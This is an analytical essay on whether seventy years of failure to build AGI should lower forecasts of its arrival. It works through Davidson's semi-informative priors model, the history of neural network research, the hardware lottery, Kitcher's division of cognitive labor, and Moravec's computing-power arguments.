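Davidson's model makes the user state how hard the problem looked before anyone started, and then works out how much the failures should change that belief. He imagines someone who went into isolation in 1956 and has since received one message a year, giving the resources spent on AI research and the news that AGI has not arrived. This person has never heard of chatbots, but does know how seldom ambitious research projects succeed quickly. He calls the estimate they should reach a "semi-informative prior". (His AGI must also cost no more than a human worker, so it is slightly harder to build than AGI as defined above.)

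### The four inputs

The model generalises Laplace's rule by leaving four settings open.

The most important input is the first-trial probability, written 1/N, which is the chance that the first trial succeeds. Laplace's rule sets it at 1/2. Davidson compares AGI with four classes of past achievement and, when a trial is a calendar year, prefers a value between 1/1000 and 1/100, with a central estimate of 1/300.

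The number of virtual successes, v, controls how firmly the user holds this starting belief. The successes are called virtual because they belong to imagined trials that came before the real ones. Laplace's rule is equivalent to having seen one success and one failure. A first-trial probability of 1/300 with one virtual success is equivalent to one success and 299 failures. With ten virtual successes and the same first-trial probability, there would be 2,990 virtual failures, and seventy real ones would hardly change the estimate.

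The user also has to choose a date from which to count failures and a definition of a trial. After n failed trials, the chance that the next one succeeds is then

1/(N + n/v).

To choose v, Davidson considers how much failures would lower the estimated chance of success under different values. Suppose the chance on the first trial is 1/100. If v is 0.1, fifty failures would cut the chance for the next trial to 1/600. He finds this drop far too large, since fifty failures in a row are not surprising when the chance of success is 1/100. If v is 10, even a hundred failures would only cut it to 1/110, which he finds too small a drop. He settles on values between 0.5 and 1.

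With v at 1, the chance of at least one success in the next m trials is m/(N − 1 + n + m). If the first-trial probability is 1/300, the chance of AGI in the first 16 years of research was 16/315, or 5.1%. After 64 years of failure, to the end of 2020, the chance for the next 16 years was 16/379, or 4.2%, which is less than one percentage point lower. The table repeats the calculation for other starting beliefs.

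| First-trial probability | Chance in the first 16 years | Chance in 16 years after 64 failures | Reduction due to failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 (Laplace) | 94% | 20% | 79% |
| 1/50 | 25% | 12% | 50% |
| 1/100 | 14% | 8.9% | 36% |
| 1/300 | 5.1% | 4.2% | 17% |
| 1/1000 | 1.6% | 1.5% | 6% |

The more strongly someone expected quick success, the more failure changes their estimate. Moving the starting belief from 1/300 to 1/1000 lowers the final estimate by 2.7 points, three times as much as all 64 failures do. A person who started at 1/300 and has seen 70 failures holds the same beliefs as someone who starts today at 1/370.

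The failures have a bigger effect on the median date. With one virtual success and a first-trial probability of 1/N, the chance of success reaches 50% after N − 1 trials, so in 1956 the central setting gave a median of 2255. After seventy failures, the median is 2395. Under this model, sceptics are right that the record should push the median much further into the future, but the chance of AGI in the next decade has barely changed.

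The starting date also matters less than one might expect. Davidson counts from 1956, and considers 2000 as an alternative because that is roughly when $1 billion could first buy a machine with the computing power of a brain. With a first-trial probability of 1/300, the later start raises the estimate for 2036 from 4.2% to 4.8%. Starting in 5000 BC, on the argument that people have been trying to automate their work since then, lowers it to 3.1% if each year counts in proportion to the technological progress made in it, because the seven millennia before 1956 then amount to only 139 modern years. Counting every year equally would lower it to 0.22%, but that treats a year in the Bronze Age as an attempt of the same quality as 1990.

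### Years, researchers or computation

Calendar years are a poor measure of effort when the effort itself is growing. Davidson's first alternative is to define a trial as a 1% rise in the total number of researcher-years that AI has received so far, where a researcher-year is one person's work for a year. He uses percentages because of a standard economic model of research, due to the economist Charles Jones:

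Ȧ = δLA^φ.

Here A is the level of AI technology, Ȧ is the speed at which it rises, L is the number of researchers and δ is a constant. The exponent φ (phi) measures how much past progress makes new progress easier (if φ is positive) or harder (if φ is negative). If φ is below 1, solving the equation makes A proportional to R^(1/(1 − φ)), where R is the total number of researcher-years so far. Each 1% rise in R then raises A by a fixed percentage. If φ is 0.5, for instance, that percentage is about 2%.

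This approach assumes that φ is below 1 and that every 1% rise in A has the same unknown chance of producing AGI. There is good evidence for the first assumption, since the number of researchers grew exponentially over the twentieth century while the rate of technological growth stayed roughly constant. The second is a judgement. It suits someone who cannot guess the necessary effort to within a factor of ten, much as Cotton-Barratt's doublings do. Treating each researcher-year as a trial would have strange results in a field that grows exponentially. It would put most of the probability of AGI within a few decades, and even after a million years of ever larger failed efforts, it would give AGI the same chance of arriving in the next year as before.

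The new unit needs its own first-trial probability. Davidson sets it so that a typical field gets the same forecast as under calendar years. He defines a typical field as one growing by 4.3% a year, the average growth of the American research workforce from 1930 to 2014. The number of AI papers had been growing by about 11% a year, so each year of AI research counts as about two and a half typical years. On this scale, the 64 years to 2020 contain about 159 failures, and the next 16 years contain another 40 trials. The chance of AGI by 2036 is then 8%, twice the calendar-year figure. The failures also affect the forecast more than they do under calendar years, since without them it would have been 12%.

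Open Philanthropy's shorter summary of the report packages this differently. It defines a trial as 4% more researchers or 20% more computation and keeps the first-trial probability at 1/300 throughout. This is nearly the same calculation in larger pieces. (At 11% growth it should give 2.75 trials a year. The summary has 3.75, which is a slip in the arithmetic.)

When the full report measures attempts by computation, each trial is a 1% increase in the largest amount ever used to train one AI system. As of 2020, the largest training run was for GPT-3, an LLM built by OpenAI. It took about 3 × 10²³ arithmetic operations and cost about $4.6 million. To convert computation into research, Davidson uses an OpenAI study of image recognition. Over seven years, better algorithms cut the computation needed for a given result by a factor of 44, equivalent to about five and a half doublings of computation,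 while total research roughly doubled. He therefore treats one doubling of research as worth five doublings of computation. This gives a 7% chance of AGI by 2036 if the largest training run by then costs $100 million, and 13% if it costs $100 billion.

Davidson also tries starting beliefs drawn from biology. A human brain performs about 10²⁴ operations by the age of thirty, and the nervous systems of all our ancestors performed perhaps 10⁴¹. One version of the model gives AGI even odds of arriving by the time a training run reaches the smaller number, and another uses the larger. The evolutionary version gives a higher chance of AGI by 2036, about 18% against 12%, even though it puts even odds at a far larger amount of computation. This is because it starts counting failures only at 10²¹ operations, the amount needed to run a brain-sized system for two weeks of debugging. Training runs had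 passed that point only recently, so there were hardly any failures to count. Davidson averages these results with the research-based one and with that of a log-uniform curve to get his central figure for computation, 15%.

| Unit of effort | Low | Central | High | High, counting from 2000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calendar years | 1% | 4% | 9% | 12% |
| Researcher-years | 2% | 8% | 15% | 25% |
| Computation | 2% | 15% | 22% | 28% |

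To combine them, he gives each unit an initial weight of 30% and assigns the remaining 10% to the possibility that AGI can't be built. He then adjusts the weights for the failures up to 2020, which shifts weight away from versions of the model that gave AGI a good chance of arriving by then. The adjustment is small with his central settings. If the calendar-year and researcher-year versions start with equal weight, the researcher-year version ends with 44% of the weight. The overall chance of AGI by 2036 is 8% (7.5% before rounding).

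For his low estimate, 1%, he uses a first-trial probability of 1/1000, leaves out computation and gives impossibility an initial weight of 20%. For his high estimate, 18%, he uses 1/100, relies mostly on researcher-years and computation, and gives most of the weight to later starting dates. He says he chose the weights by intuition.

Open Philanthropy's summary concludes that the failure to build AGI by 2020 tends to keep the probability of AGI by 2036 from going above 15%, but does not justify a probability below 5%.

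The upper limit exists because failure reduces confident starting beliefs the most, especially if the user allows that AGI might be impossible. With an initial 20% probability that AGI is impossible and calendar years as trials, a first-trial probability of 1/50 gives 7.9% for 2036. Raising the first-trial probability to 1/10 lowers the result to 5.9%, because the failures then raise the probability of impossibility to 67%. This effect is much smaller with late starting dates, which is why the last column of the table exceeds 15%.

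The lower limit follows from the formula. A person who ends up at 5% for 2036, counting calendar years from 1956, must have started with a first-trial probability of about 1/240. Before any failures, that implied a 6.3% chance over 16 years, so the failures lowered the probability by only about a fifth. They lowered it by even less for anyone who ends up below 5%. This limit depends on v, the number of virtual successes. If v is 0.1, someone who began at 1/100 would now be at 2.0%, and the failures would explain much of why that figure is so low. That setting fits a person who is convinced that AGI is either very easy or extremely hard, and the evidence the model allows gives no reason to think so.

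### The years since 2020

Six more years have passed since the period the model covers, counting 2026 as a failure. Davidson calculated in advance that if AGI had not arrived by the end of 2025, his central estimate for 2036 should fall from 8.0% to 4.6%. As with Laplace's rule, some of that drop reflects the shorter time remaining. When each calendar year counts as one attempt, his central settings give a chance of AGI in a ten-year period that has fallen only from 2.68% after 64 failures to 2.64% after 70.

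Measuring in units of computation gives a quite different result. Suppose the largest training run so far has used about 5 × 10²⁶ operations, which is a rough figure because companies rarely publish theirs. That is nearly 1,700 times as many as GPT-3 used, equivalent to about 745 successive increases of 1%.

Each of the 745 failed steps is weaker evidence than a failed calendar year, because a smaller step had a smaller chance of success to begin with. On Davidson's conversion, about 21 of these steps equal one year of typical research, so each has a first-trial probability of only about 1/6,300. About 4,100 steps had already failed between 1956 and GPT-3. The 745 new failures lower the chance for the next step by 7%, while six failed calendar years lower the chance for the next year by less than 2%.

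The next table puts all three units on the same scale, with one trial equal to one year of research in a typical field. It uses the central settings and the assumptions that the number of researchers will keep growing by 11% a year and that computation will keep growing as fast as it has since 2020.

| Unit of effort | Failures, 1957–2020 | Failures, 2021–2026 | Trials, 2027–2036 | Chance of AGI, 2027–2036 |
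|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calendar years | 64 | 6 | 10 | 2.6% |
| Researcher-years | 159 | 15 | 25 | 5.0% |
| Computation | 193 | 35 | 59 | 10% |

The way of counting attempts that makes recent failure look worst also gives the best odds for the next decade, because if rapid growth continues, it will add even more attempts than it has so far. A sceptic who counts the past six years as 35 years' worth of failure can't count the next ten as only ten years' worth of opportunity.

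The 10% depends on growth that may not last. Davidson's central forecast was that the largest training run by 2036 would cost $1 billion and that computation would be a hundred times cheaper than in 2020, which implies about 6.5 × 10²⁷ operations. If the current record is 5 × 10²⁶, the field has already completed about three quarters of the doublings in that forecast, with ten years to go. If growth stopped at his forecast, the remaining steps would have only a 2.3% chance of success. The estimate therefore depends much more on whether the field can keep increasing computation than on what the failures since 2020 mean.

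Recent failure matters more in the evolutionary version, which excludes everything below 10²¹ operations. More than half of the failed doublings of computation it counts have come since GPT-3, but they only lower its chance of success in the next tenfold increase from 4.3% to 3.7%. Training runs have also gone far beyond the 10²⁴ operations of a human upbringing. The model gave that amount only a 50% chance of being enough, so the failure doesn't refute it as it would refute someone who was certain. The model assigned only about 4 percentage points of probability to success between GPT-3 and today's largest runs.

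All this assumes that a larger training run is an attempt at AGI. Davidson includes computation as one hypothesis about what drives progress. Someone who thinks larger LLMs will never produce AGI should reject that hypothesis, and then the 745 steps are neither a reason for hope nor much of a failure, because none of them could have produced AGI. But they can't consistently dismiss these training runs as irrelevant to AGI and also cite their failure as strong evidence that AGI is hard.

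### Can anyone say what the first trial was?

An obvious objection to the model is that "the first trial" doesn't refer to anything, since no event in 1957 was *the* first attempt at AGI. The problem looks worse if trials are measured by percentage increases in research, because going from no research to any research is an infinite increase.

Davidson avoids the infinity by starting from a small positive amount. For computation, he starts with what one dollar could buy in 1956, so the first trial raises spending from $1 to $1.01. Starting from $10 or $100 would raise his estimate for 2036 by only about one or two percentage points. The size of the steps doesn't matter either, provided they are small and the first-trial probability shrinks with them. His calculations use rises of 0.01%.

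His deeper reply is that the model does not need trials. The same mathematics gives a probability distribution over the total effort that AGI will require, and "a first-trial probability of 1/300" is shorthand for a 25% chance of success within a century and a 50% chance within 299 years. This answers the complaint, but it also shows that the model's most important input is a guess about how long AGI will take.

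The philosophers Alan Hájek and Jeremy Strasser (jointly), the economist Robin Hanson and the computer scientist Joseph Halpern reviewed the report. Halpern thought it the most serious attempt at the question he had seen, but he would not have bet money on its conclusions. He objected to expressing such uncertainty as a single probability. Someone who knows that a coin is fair and someone who knows nothing about it may both give heads a 50% chance, but only the first has good grounds for it. Averaging many versions of the model into 8% hides the same difference. Halpern wanted to keep the competing probabilities separate, weight each one, and choose the action that minimises expected regret, where regret is the shortfall from the best action one could have taken.

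In reply, Davidson showed with a small example that this could change a decision. Suppose there are five equally plausible views, and only one holds that AGI is near. Investing in safety research is worth 3 if AGI is near and 0 if it is far away, while not investing is worth 1 either way. Investing is worth 3/5 on average, so someone who goes by averages doesn't invest. But failing to invest when AGI is near leads to a regret of 2, and investing when it is far away leads to a regret of only 1, so someone who wants to limit the worst regret invests. Davidson accepted that merging the probabilities into one suits only some ways of making decisions, and he accepted Halpern's point that the report probably misses important factors nobody has thought of.

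A more basic objection is that research isn't a series of independent trials with a constant chance of success. Each advance builds on earlier ones, so AGI was far less likely in 1957 than in 1970, yet the model puts the highest chance in the first year. Davidson discussed this at length in his answer to Hájek and Strasser. One remedy is to start counting later, say in 1966. He also tested versions in which AGI needs several separate achievements, each with its own unknown difficulty. If the chance of success within the first century stays at 25%, requiring two achievements raises the estimate for 2036 from 4.2% to 5.4%, and requiring a hundred raises it to 6.9%. In these versions, success is nearly impossible in the early years, so failure in those years is less informative and more of the 25% is left for later.

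That result holds only for someone who has no idea how many of the achievements are still missing. The estimate is very different if they know that several are. Davidson illustrates this by giving each missing achievement Laplace's optimistic first-trial probability of 1/2 and assuming 64 years of failure on all of them. The chance of AGI by 2036 is then 20% with one achievement missing, 4% with two and 0.8% with three. A sceptic who agrees with LeCun that a few conceptual breakthroughs are missing could get a very low estimate this way, and the past failures would be the main reason for it.

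The argument assumes that the missing pieces are independent, so that solving one gives no help or encouragement with the others. This is a strong assumption, because it implies that if researchers had solved 997 out of a thousand problems, the last three would be no easier as a result. The argument also assumes that researchers have been attempting all three pieces since 1956. If they had worked on them for only five years, the same arithmetic would give a 38% chance of solving all three in the next sixteen years.

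## Whether many able people trying means the good ideas are used up

Davidson's units measure how much effort researchers have put in, but not how many different things they have tried. According to the version of the argument that rests on talent, people as able as Minsky, McCarthy and Simon would have found a solution if one had been within reach, so the good ideas must be used up. This follows only if those researchers tried a wide range of ideas, or had sound reasons for rejecting the ones they didn't try.

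An approach to AGI here means a line of research with shared core assumptions and methods. Suppose that each approach has a 10% chance of being workable, and that enough able people work on each one to find out whether it is. If researchers try 40 independent approaches, the chance that all of them fail is 0.9⁴⁰, or about 1.5%. If they try only 4, it is about 66%. Adding people to the same approaches wouldn't change these figures. A bigger team makes it more likely that a workable approach gets a fair trial, but the example already assumes that each one does, and more people can't make an unworkable approach work.

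The next table shows how these failures should change someone's beliefs. The person starts out thinking the problem is equally likely to be fairly easy, with each approach having a 10% chance of working, or hard, with each having a 1% chance.

| Independent approaches, all failed | Chance of this if the problem is fairly easy | Chance of this if it is hard | Probability afterwards that it is fairly easy |
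|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 66% | 96% | 41% |
| 10 | 35% | 90% | 28% |
| 40 | 1.5% | 67% | 2% |

Approaches with different names can also fail for the same reason. Suppose there is a 50% chance that the computers of the day are too slow for any of the forty approaches, and that each has a 20% chance of working if the computers are fast enough. Each approach still has a 10% chance overall, but the chance that all forty fail is 50%, rather than the 1.5% it would be if they were independent. Six or seven independent approaches would have about the same chance of all failing. If all forty do fail, the reason is almost certainly that the computers were too slow, and the failures are almost no evidence about how any of the approaches would do on a faster machine.

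### How neural networks lost their researchers

In the 1960s AI had two main approaches. Symbolic AI represented knowledge as symbols and manipulated them by explicit rules. Neural networks learned from examples by adjusting the strength of their connections. The best-known early network was the perceptron, which Frank Rosenblatt developed in the late 1950s with money from the US Office of Naval Research. For *Historical Sociology of Neural Network Research*, Olazaran (1991) interviewed many of the people involved and found both parts of the usual account inaccurate, that Minsky and Papert's book *Perceptrons* proved in 1969 that neural networks were hopeless and that researchers sensibly gave them up.

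The proofs in *Perceptrons* concerned networks with a single layer of adjustable connections, which have severe trouble with tasks such as telling whether a figure is all in one piece. Rosenblatt had already repeatedly admitted these limits in print. He and his colleagues saw them as a reason to study networks with more layers, which can make finer distinctions but which nobody yet knew how to train well. Minsky and Papert offered no proof about those networks. They gave an "intuitive judgement that the extension is sterile" and called confirming or rejecting it an important research problem. Papert (1988) later compared the standard history of neural networks, including his own role in it, to a romantic story with echoes of a fairy tale.

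Most of the field had also left before the book appeared. Bernard Widrow's group had turned to signal processing for antennas and telephone systems. A group at the Stanford Research Institute stopped when its funding ran out in 1966, and moved into robotics based on symbolic AI. Rosenblatt carried on until he died in a boating accident in 1971, but he never got the money for the large machines he wanted. ARPA (now DARPA) had chosen symbolic AI, and Marvin Denicoff, who worked at the Office of Naval Research, told Olazaran that his office could offer $40,000 or $50,000 when ARPA could spend hundreds of thousands or even millions.

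The funders had their reasons. Marshall Yovits, who had backed Rosenblatt at the Office of Naval Research, thought it would have been pointless to build a large machine from the components of the time. Denicoff doubted that more money would necessarily have led to more progress. Olazaran goes further than his evidence requires when he argues that neither side's case was intrinsically better and that the winners' case seemed better because they had won. But a reader can reject that theory of science and still accept his history. In 1969 nobody could train the networks Rosenblatt wanted, so it was reasonable to doubt them. Those doubts were about what people could do with the networks at the time, and the decade of neglect that followed was not further evidence against them.

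In 1976 Simon and Allen Newell listed "the absence of specific competing hypotheses" about how intelligence might work among the evidence for the symbolic approach. One reason for that absence was that neural networks, the main competitor, had lost most of their researchers and their funding. Anyone who argues that many able people have already tried and failed also treats neglect as evidence if they count the years after 1969 as a time when such people tested neural networks and found them inadequate. A handful of researchers, including Stephen Grossberg, kept working on neural networks through the 1970s, but most of the field's talent was testing variations on the symbolic approach.

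### Ideas that suited the machines

Merit may be only part of the reason able people picked the symbolic approach. In *The Hardware Lottery* (2020), Sara Hooker uses the term "hardware lottery" for cases in which an idea wins because it suits the available hardware and software, not because it is better than the alternatives.

An ordinary processor carries out instructions one after another and fetches data from memory through a single channel. This suits programs that follow logical rules. A neural network needs enormous numbers of simple multiplications, which are best done all at once, and on ordinary processors, moving data to and from memory made networks with many layers impractical to train. Programming languages also gave logic-based methods an advantage. Until the mid-1990s, most AI students had to master LISP or Prolog, which made logical expressions easy to write and neural networks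 cumbersome. Even most of the unconventional computers that engineers built in the 1980s, including the machines of Japan's Fifth Generation project, favoured logic programming.

The chips that revived neural networks came from outside the field. Manufacturers had developed graphics processing units (GPUs) for video games and animation, which also need many simple calculations at once, and in the 2000s researchers began using them to train networks. Hooker notes that in 2012 a team at Google used 16,000 processor cores to train a network that could recognise cats, and that a year later another team matched it with two cores and four GPUs.

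Neural networks are a convenient example because everyone now knows they work. For most ideas that lost out, nobody can say whether they would have succeeded on different hardware, and Hooker concedes that this is hard to establish. Researchers can also influence what manufacturers build. *First Tragedy, then Parse* (2023), a paper on the upheaval that LLMs caused in language research, recommends writing algorithms for new kinds of hardware before it is widely available, to create a market for it. But the same paper cites the historian of science Thomas Kuhn's point that the dominant approach shapes the development of new tools. The hardware lottery is therefore no reason to think that the discarded ideas are mostly good, but it does weaken the inference that an idea was not worth trying because the ablest people passed it over.

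### Why clever people crowd together

Researchers can all crowd into one approach without anyone making a mistake. In *The Division of Cognitive Labor*, the philosopher Kitcher (1990) imagines chemists who want to know the structure of a molecule. They can study it with X-rays or build models by guesswork. Everyone agrees that a chemist has better odds with X-rays, so they all rationally choose X-rays. But only guesswork could have succeeded, so the structure remains unknown. An outsider who saw so many able chemists fail for so long might conclude that the problem was extremely difficult.

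In his model, a method with n people working on it has a chance p(1 − e^(−kn)) of success. The ceiling, p, is the chance with unlimited staff, and k measures how quickly extra people help. If there are N people and two methods with ceilings p₁ and p₂, which cannot both succeed, the best number to put on the first method is

(kN + ln p₁ − ln p₂) / 2k.

Suppose there are a hundred chemists, k is 0.05, and the ceilings are 60% for X-rays and 30% for guesswork with models. If all of them use X-rays, their joint chance of success is 60%. If 57 use X-rays and 43 build models, it is 83%, even though everyone agrees that building models is the worse method.

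Scientists competing for a prize can arrive at most of this division without a planner. Kitcher supposes that whoever finds the structure wins the prize, and that everyone using the successful method is equally likely to be that person. Someone who wants the prize will then avoid a crowded method, because each person using it has a smaller chance of winning. In the example, the chemists settle at 72 on X-rays and 28 on guesswork, which gives a joint chance of 81%, nearly as good as under central direction.

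This stops working when a method needs a critical mass of people before it produces anything. Suppose that progress is slow at first and that either method needs thirty people to reach its ceiling. Assigning at least thirty people to each would give a 90% chance of success. But if all hundred start on X-rays, each has a 0.6% chance of the prize, and anyone who leaves alone to build models has only about 0.1%, so nobody leaves. Kitcher found that larger communities get stuck this way more easily, and suggested that powerful laboratory heads could help, since they can take their staff with them. In this example, if eight people moved together, each would have slightly better odds than before, and others would then gain by following. Rosenblatt had the opposite experience: the other groups left, and his own became too poor to attract them back.

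The model assumes that scientists have a fair idea of each method's chances, and the philosophers Michael Weisberg and Ryan Muldoon have criticised it. In the alternative that Weisberg outlines in *Division of Cognitive Labor*, researchers explore an unknown landscape and learn what each approach is worth only by trying it. This is closer to AI, where nobody in 1969 could have estimated the chances of multilayer networks succeeding. Crowding also does more harm under this alternative, because a community that stays in one part of the landscape never learns what the rest contains.

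### When someone would have done it already

People often dismiss a neglected idea by saying that if it were any good, someone would have done it already. In his 2017 book *Inadequate Equilibria*, MIRI co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky tried to work out when this is a good argument. He begins with the old joke about the economist who sees a $20 bill on the pavement and says it must be fake, because somebody would have picked up a real one. The economist's suspicion is silly on a quiet street, but sensible if the bill has been lying for hours on the floor of Grand Central Station in New York.

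An amateur who thinks he has found a large error in share prices is almost certainly wrong. Thousands of clever people look for such errors, anyone who finds one can make a fortune, the results come quickly, and no committee can forbid the trade. The Bank of Japan's monetary policy was at the other extreme. After reading some economics blogs, Yudkowsky believed the bank was creating too little money. He didn't think this was arrogant, because only the bank could correct the mistake and its governors earned no bonus for doing so.

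Research falls between these cases. Yudkowsky describes a simplified academic world in which a project needs a willing researcher and a willing funder. Researchers compete for citations and funders for prestige. They will quickly use up every project that brings plenty of both, while an enormously valuable project that brings neither may stay undone for decades. A single unusual researcher can't change this, because he still needs an unusual funder. On this account, able people use up the opportunities to get what they are competing for, which may be only loosely connected with solving the problem. Rosenblatt was a willing researcher who could not find funding on the scale he needed.

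Anybody with a bad idea can blame the system for ignoring it. The blogger Scott Alexander, in a passage of his review that Arnold Kling reproduces in *Scott Alexander on Eliezer Yudkowsky*, explains the outside view as noticing that you feel you are right, but that most people in your situation are wrong. Plenty of people believe they have found the neglected key to AGI, and nearly all of them must be mistaken. Another review, also called *Inadequate Equilibria* (2017), says that Yudkowsky went "a bit overboard" in attacking this way of thinking. In the book's last chapter, *Against Shooting Yourself in the Foot*, Yudkowsky argues that modesty and immodesty are both bad rules because people overcorrect with either, and that they should look at the details of the case. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson, in his *Review of "Inadequate Equilibria," by Eliezer Yudkowsky*, similarly accepts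 contrarianism where bad incentives stop even the experts who know better from acting on what they know.

The outside view is good advice for someone with a pet theory of intelligence, but it gives much less support to the argument from past failure. Suppose there are a hundred neglected approaches to AGI, each with an independent 2% chance of being workable. Each approach's champion is 98% likely to be wrong and should probably admit it. Yet there is an 87% chance that at least one approach is workable, and a forecaster doesn't need to know which one.

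### Many attempts today, or few

AI now meets more of Yudkowsky's conditions than it did in 1969, because success would be worth a fortune and many organisations are competing for it. If an idea is easy to test on existing LLMs and would improve them within months, someone has probably tried it. The argument is much weaker for an idea that needs years of work, performs worse than an LLM for most of that time and runs badly on current chips.

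Such ideas face the hardware lottery again, this time because the hardware suits neural networks. Hooker cites Paul Barham and Michael Isard's 2019 experience with capsule networks, an unusual design for image recognition. These ran reasonably well on ordinary processors, but their performance collapsed on chips tuned to the operations that standard networks use. A new chip typically cost $30 million to $80 million and took two or three years to develop, so manufacturers preferred to serve models that already had customers. *Beyond Moore's Law* (2025) extends the warning to the Transformer, the network design behind today's LLMs. It argues that because chip designers optimise for Transformers, the field may neglect alternatives such as text diffusion, which produces a passage by refining all of it in stages instead of writing it one word after another. This argument about incentives does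 not include a count of the researchers whom the chips have deterred.

In the 2025 exchange with Byrnes, Bouchard also complained about funding. Richard Sutton, a Turing Award winner with his own plan for reaching AGI, has said that fundamental AI research struggles to get funded, and Bouchard inferred that people without Sutton's reputation must have a harder time. He suggested that even if someone has already published the key insight, that person is probably now working on an LLM for a McDonald's drive-through. Byrnes answered that there are a great many other research programmes, some of which have gone on for decades in papers hardly anyone reads. Both could be right, since there may be many approaches with only a few people on each, which in Kitcher's critical-mass model is almost as bad as having nobody on them. But both men were reporting impressions, and figures for how researchers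 and money are divided between approaches would be better evidence.

It is also unclear whether LLMs are one approach or many. A laboratory that finds a new way to train its models, or lets them work longer on each problem, is trying something new but still relying on LLMs. Whether such variations count as separate attempts depends on whether they would all fail for the same reason. If every LLM lacks something essential, as LeCun believes, then a thousand ways of improving them are close to a single attempt, just as forty approaches were when they all needed a faster computer. If the obstacles are separate engineering problems, the variations are closer to many attempts.

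A concentrated field can still contain a lot of variety if it is large enough. If AI research has grown 11% a year, as Davidson assumed, it is now about 345 times as large as it was in 1970. Even if only 1% of today's researchers work on something other than the main approach, they would still outnumber the entire field of 1970 by more than three to one. They are also better equipped, though many will need far more computation than a small group can afford.

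If someone thinks that LLMs can become AGI, the crowding into LLMs is a reason to expect it sooner, and the failures before 2017, when the Transformer appeared, have little bearing on that forecast. Someone who thinks they can't should instead expect a longer wait, because the approach that will eventually work is probably short of people and money. But this second forecast depends on how the field divides its effort now, which could change quickly. If LLMs stopped improving, thousands of trained researchers would have less to gain from staying with them and a reason to try something else.

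## Why the earlier efforts failed

A failed attempt is evidence that a problem is hard only if the attempt could have succeeded. People looked at Jupiter for thousands of years without noticing its moons, but that was no evidence against the moons, because the naked eye can't pick them out from the planet's glare. In January 1610 Galileo turned a telescope on Jupiter and found four within a week.

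Past failures in AI may be only weak evidence about when AGI will arrive, if researchers spent decades using computers on which no method could have worked. Suppose someone in 1956 gave equal odds to two possibilities. Either AGI was within reach, meaning that each year of research would have a 10% chance of producing it once computers were fast enough, or it was out of reach for the foreseeable future on any computer. If computers were fast enough from the start, seventy years of research have failed. That had only a 0.06% chance of happening if AGI was within reach, so the probability that it is within reach falls from 50% to 0.06%. If computers became fast enough only in 2017, just the last ten years count as evidence. Ten years of failure had a 35% chance of happening even with AGI within reach, so the probability falls only to 26%.

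| First year with fast enough computers | Fair tests failed by the end of 2026 | Probability that AGI is within reach | Chance of AGI by the end of 2036 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1957 | 70 | 0.06% | 0.04% |
| 1997 | 30 | 4% | 2.6% |
| 2007 | 20 | 11% | 7% |
| 2017 | 10 | 26% | 17% |
| 2022 | 5 | 37% | 24% |
| 2027 | 0 | 50% | 33% |

The record of failure is the same in every row, but the chance that general intelligence arrives in the next decade ranges from about one in 2,500 to one in three.

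Someone who doesn't know which row is right can spread their belief over several. Suppose they start with a 25% chance that AGI is within reach and computers have been fast enough since 1957, a 25% chance that it is within reach but computers have been fast enough only since 2017, and a 50% chance that it is out of reach. After seventy failures, they should assign a 15% chance to AGI being within reach, with nearly all of that on the later date. So the failures are some evidence that if AGI can be built at all, the early attempts had no chance.

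This argument is convenient for anyone whose favourite theory has failed, since they can always claim that the real test hasn't started. It is persuasive only with separate evidence about when the fair tests began, preferably from someone who named the date in advance, as Hans Moravec did.

### Computers far weaker than brains

Moravec (1976), in *The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE*, compared human vision with the PDP-10, the computer that most AI laboratories used at the time. He estimated that the visual system performs 10,000 simple operations a second, such as finding all the edges, on a million-point image. The PDP-10 needed 160 seconds for one such operation, which made it 1.6 million times slower. Moravec thought this gap was a main reason for the field's disappointing progress. He compared AI with the early history of flight. Birds had proved that flight was possible, and with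 enough power "a shingle will fly", but inventors had feeble engines and so had to search for a near-perfect wing.

John McCarthy disagreed in his *Comments on "The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE" by Hans Moravec* (1976). He thought that existing computers could reach human-level intelligence if people programmed them well enough, and that existing ideas might fall short even with a billion times the power. He also pointed out that, on Moravec's figures, a PDP-10 could fully process one picture in 160,000 seconds, or just under two days. If brute force could solve vision, he argued, Moravec should have been able to demonstrate it, slowly, on the computer he had.

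That was a good reply to the claim that researchers already knew how to do it and lacked only speed, but it leaves out how slow computers hold back research. When each picture takes two days, nobody can try many ideas. The programs that eventually learned to recognise objects did it by going through a million or more labelled pictures many times. At McCarthy's rate, one pass through a million pictures would take about 5,000 years.

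In *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, Moravec (1998) later estimated the computing power needed to match the whole brain. He started from the retina, the part of the nervous system that robot vision imitates best. The retina detects edges and motion at about a million points, ten times a second. Vision programs used about 100 instructions for each detection, so matching the retina takes 1,000 MIPS (million instructions per second). The brain is about 100,000 times as large, so matching it takes about 100 million MIPS.

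AI researchers had been working with about one MIPS (million instructions per second). Computers became a hundred thousand times more powerful between 1960 and 1990, but Moravec found that the power available to a typical AI program hardly changed. The field had less money for each researcher and used the progress in hardware to buy cheaper machines instead of faster ones. One MIPS cost a few million dollars in the 1960s, $100,000 in the early 1980s and $1,000 by 1990. In his view, AI "marked time" for thirty years. An essay from the Foresight Institute excuses the founders' optimism on similar grounds, since a machine that solved differential equations with ease must have seemed powerful enough to play with children's blocks.

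Moravec's best evidence is that AI did better wherever it had more computing power. Manufacturers lent their fastest machines for computer chess to get publicity, and chess programs improved steadily for four decades. Programs that read printed text, recognised speech and steered vehicles started to work in the 1990s, when the power of researchers' desktop computers was doubling every year.

Robin Hanson doubted that these examples were typical. In *Peer Commentary on Moravec's Paper* (1998), he pointed out that many AI researchers had avoided chess, vision and speech precisely because those fields seemed to need fast computers. They had chosen problems where the difficulty seemed to be how much knowledge a program had, which faster hardware would not increase. Moravec answered that Newell, Simon and McCarthy had made "a giant mistake" in trying to copy only the conscious surface of thought,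 when most of human intelligence is unconscious and needs vast amounts of both computing and knowledge. Hanson then asked whether faster hardware would help researchers collect all that knowledge sooner. Moravec conceded that other bottlenecks would appear if a few researchers suddenly received enormous computers, but he still thought that computing power determined how fast AI progressed.

LLMs have since settled much of this in Moravec's favour. They get their knowledge by processing huge amounts of text, so computation turned out to be a way of acquiring knowledge as well as using it. But they also needed the text, and hardly any of it existed in machine-readable form in 1975, so computing power was not the only thing missing.

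No one in the twentieth century, however talented, had enough computing power to give the method behind GPT-3 a fair test. A computer running at one MIPS would need more than nine billion years to train GPT-3, and one of the leading supercomputers of 1998, at three million MIPS, would need about 3,000 years. There might be a route to AGI that needs far less computing power and that the pioneers could have found, as McCarthy believed, but researchers have not found it in seventy years of searching.

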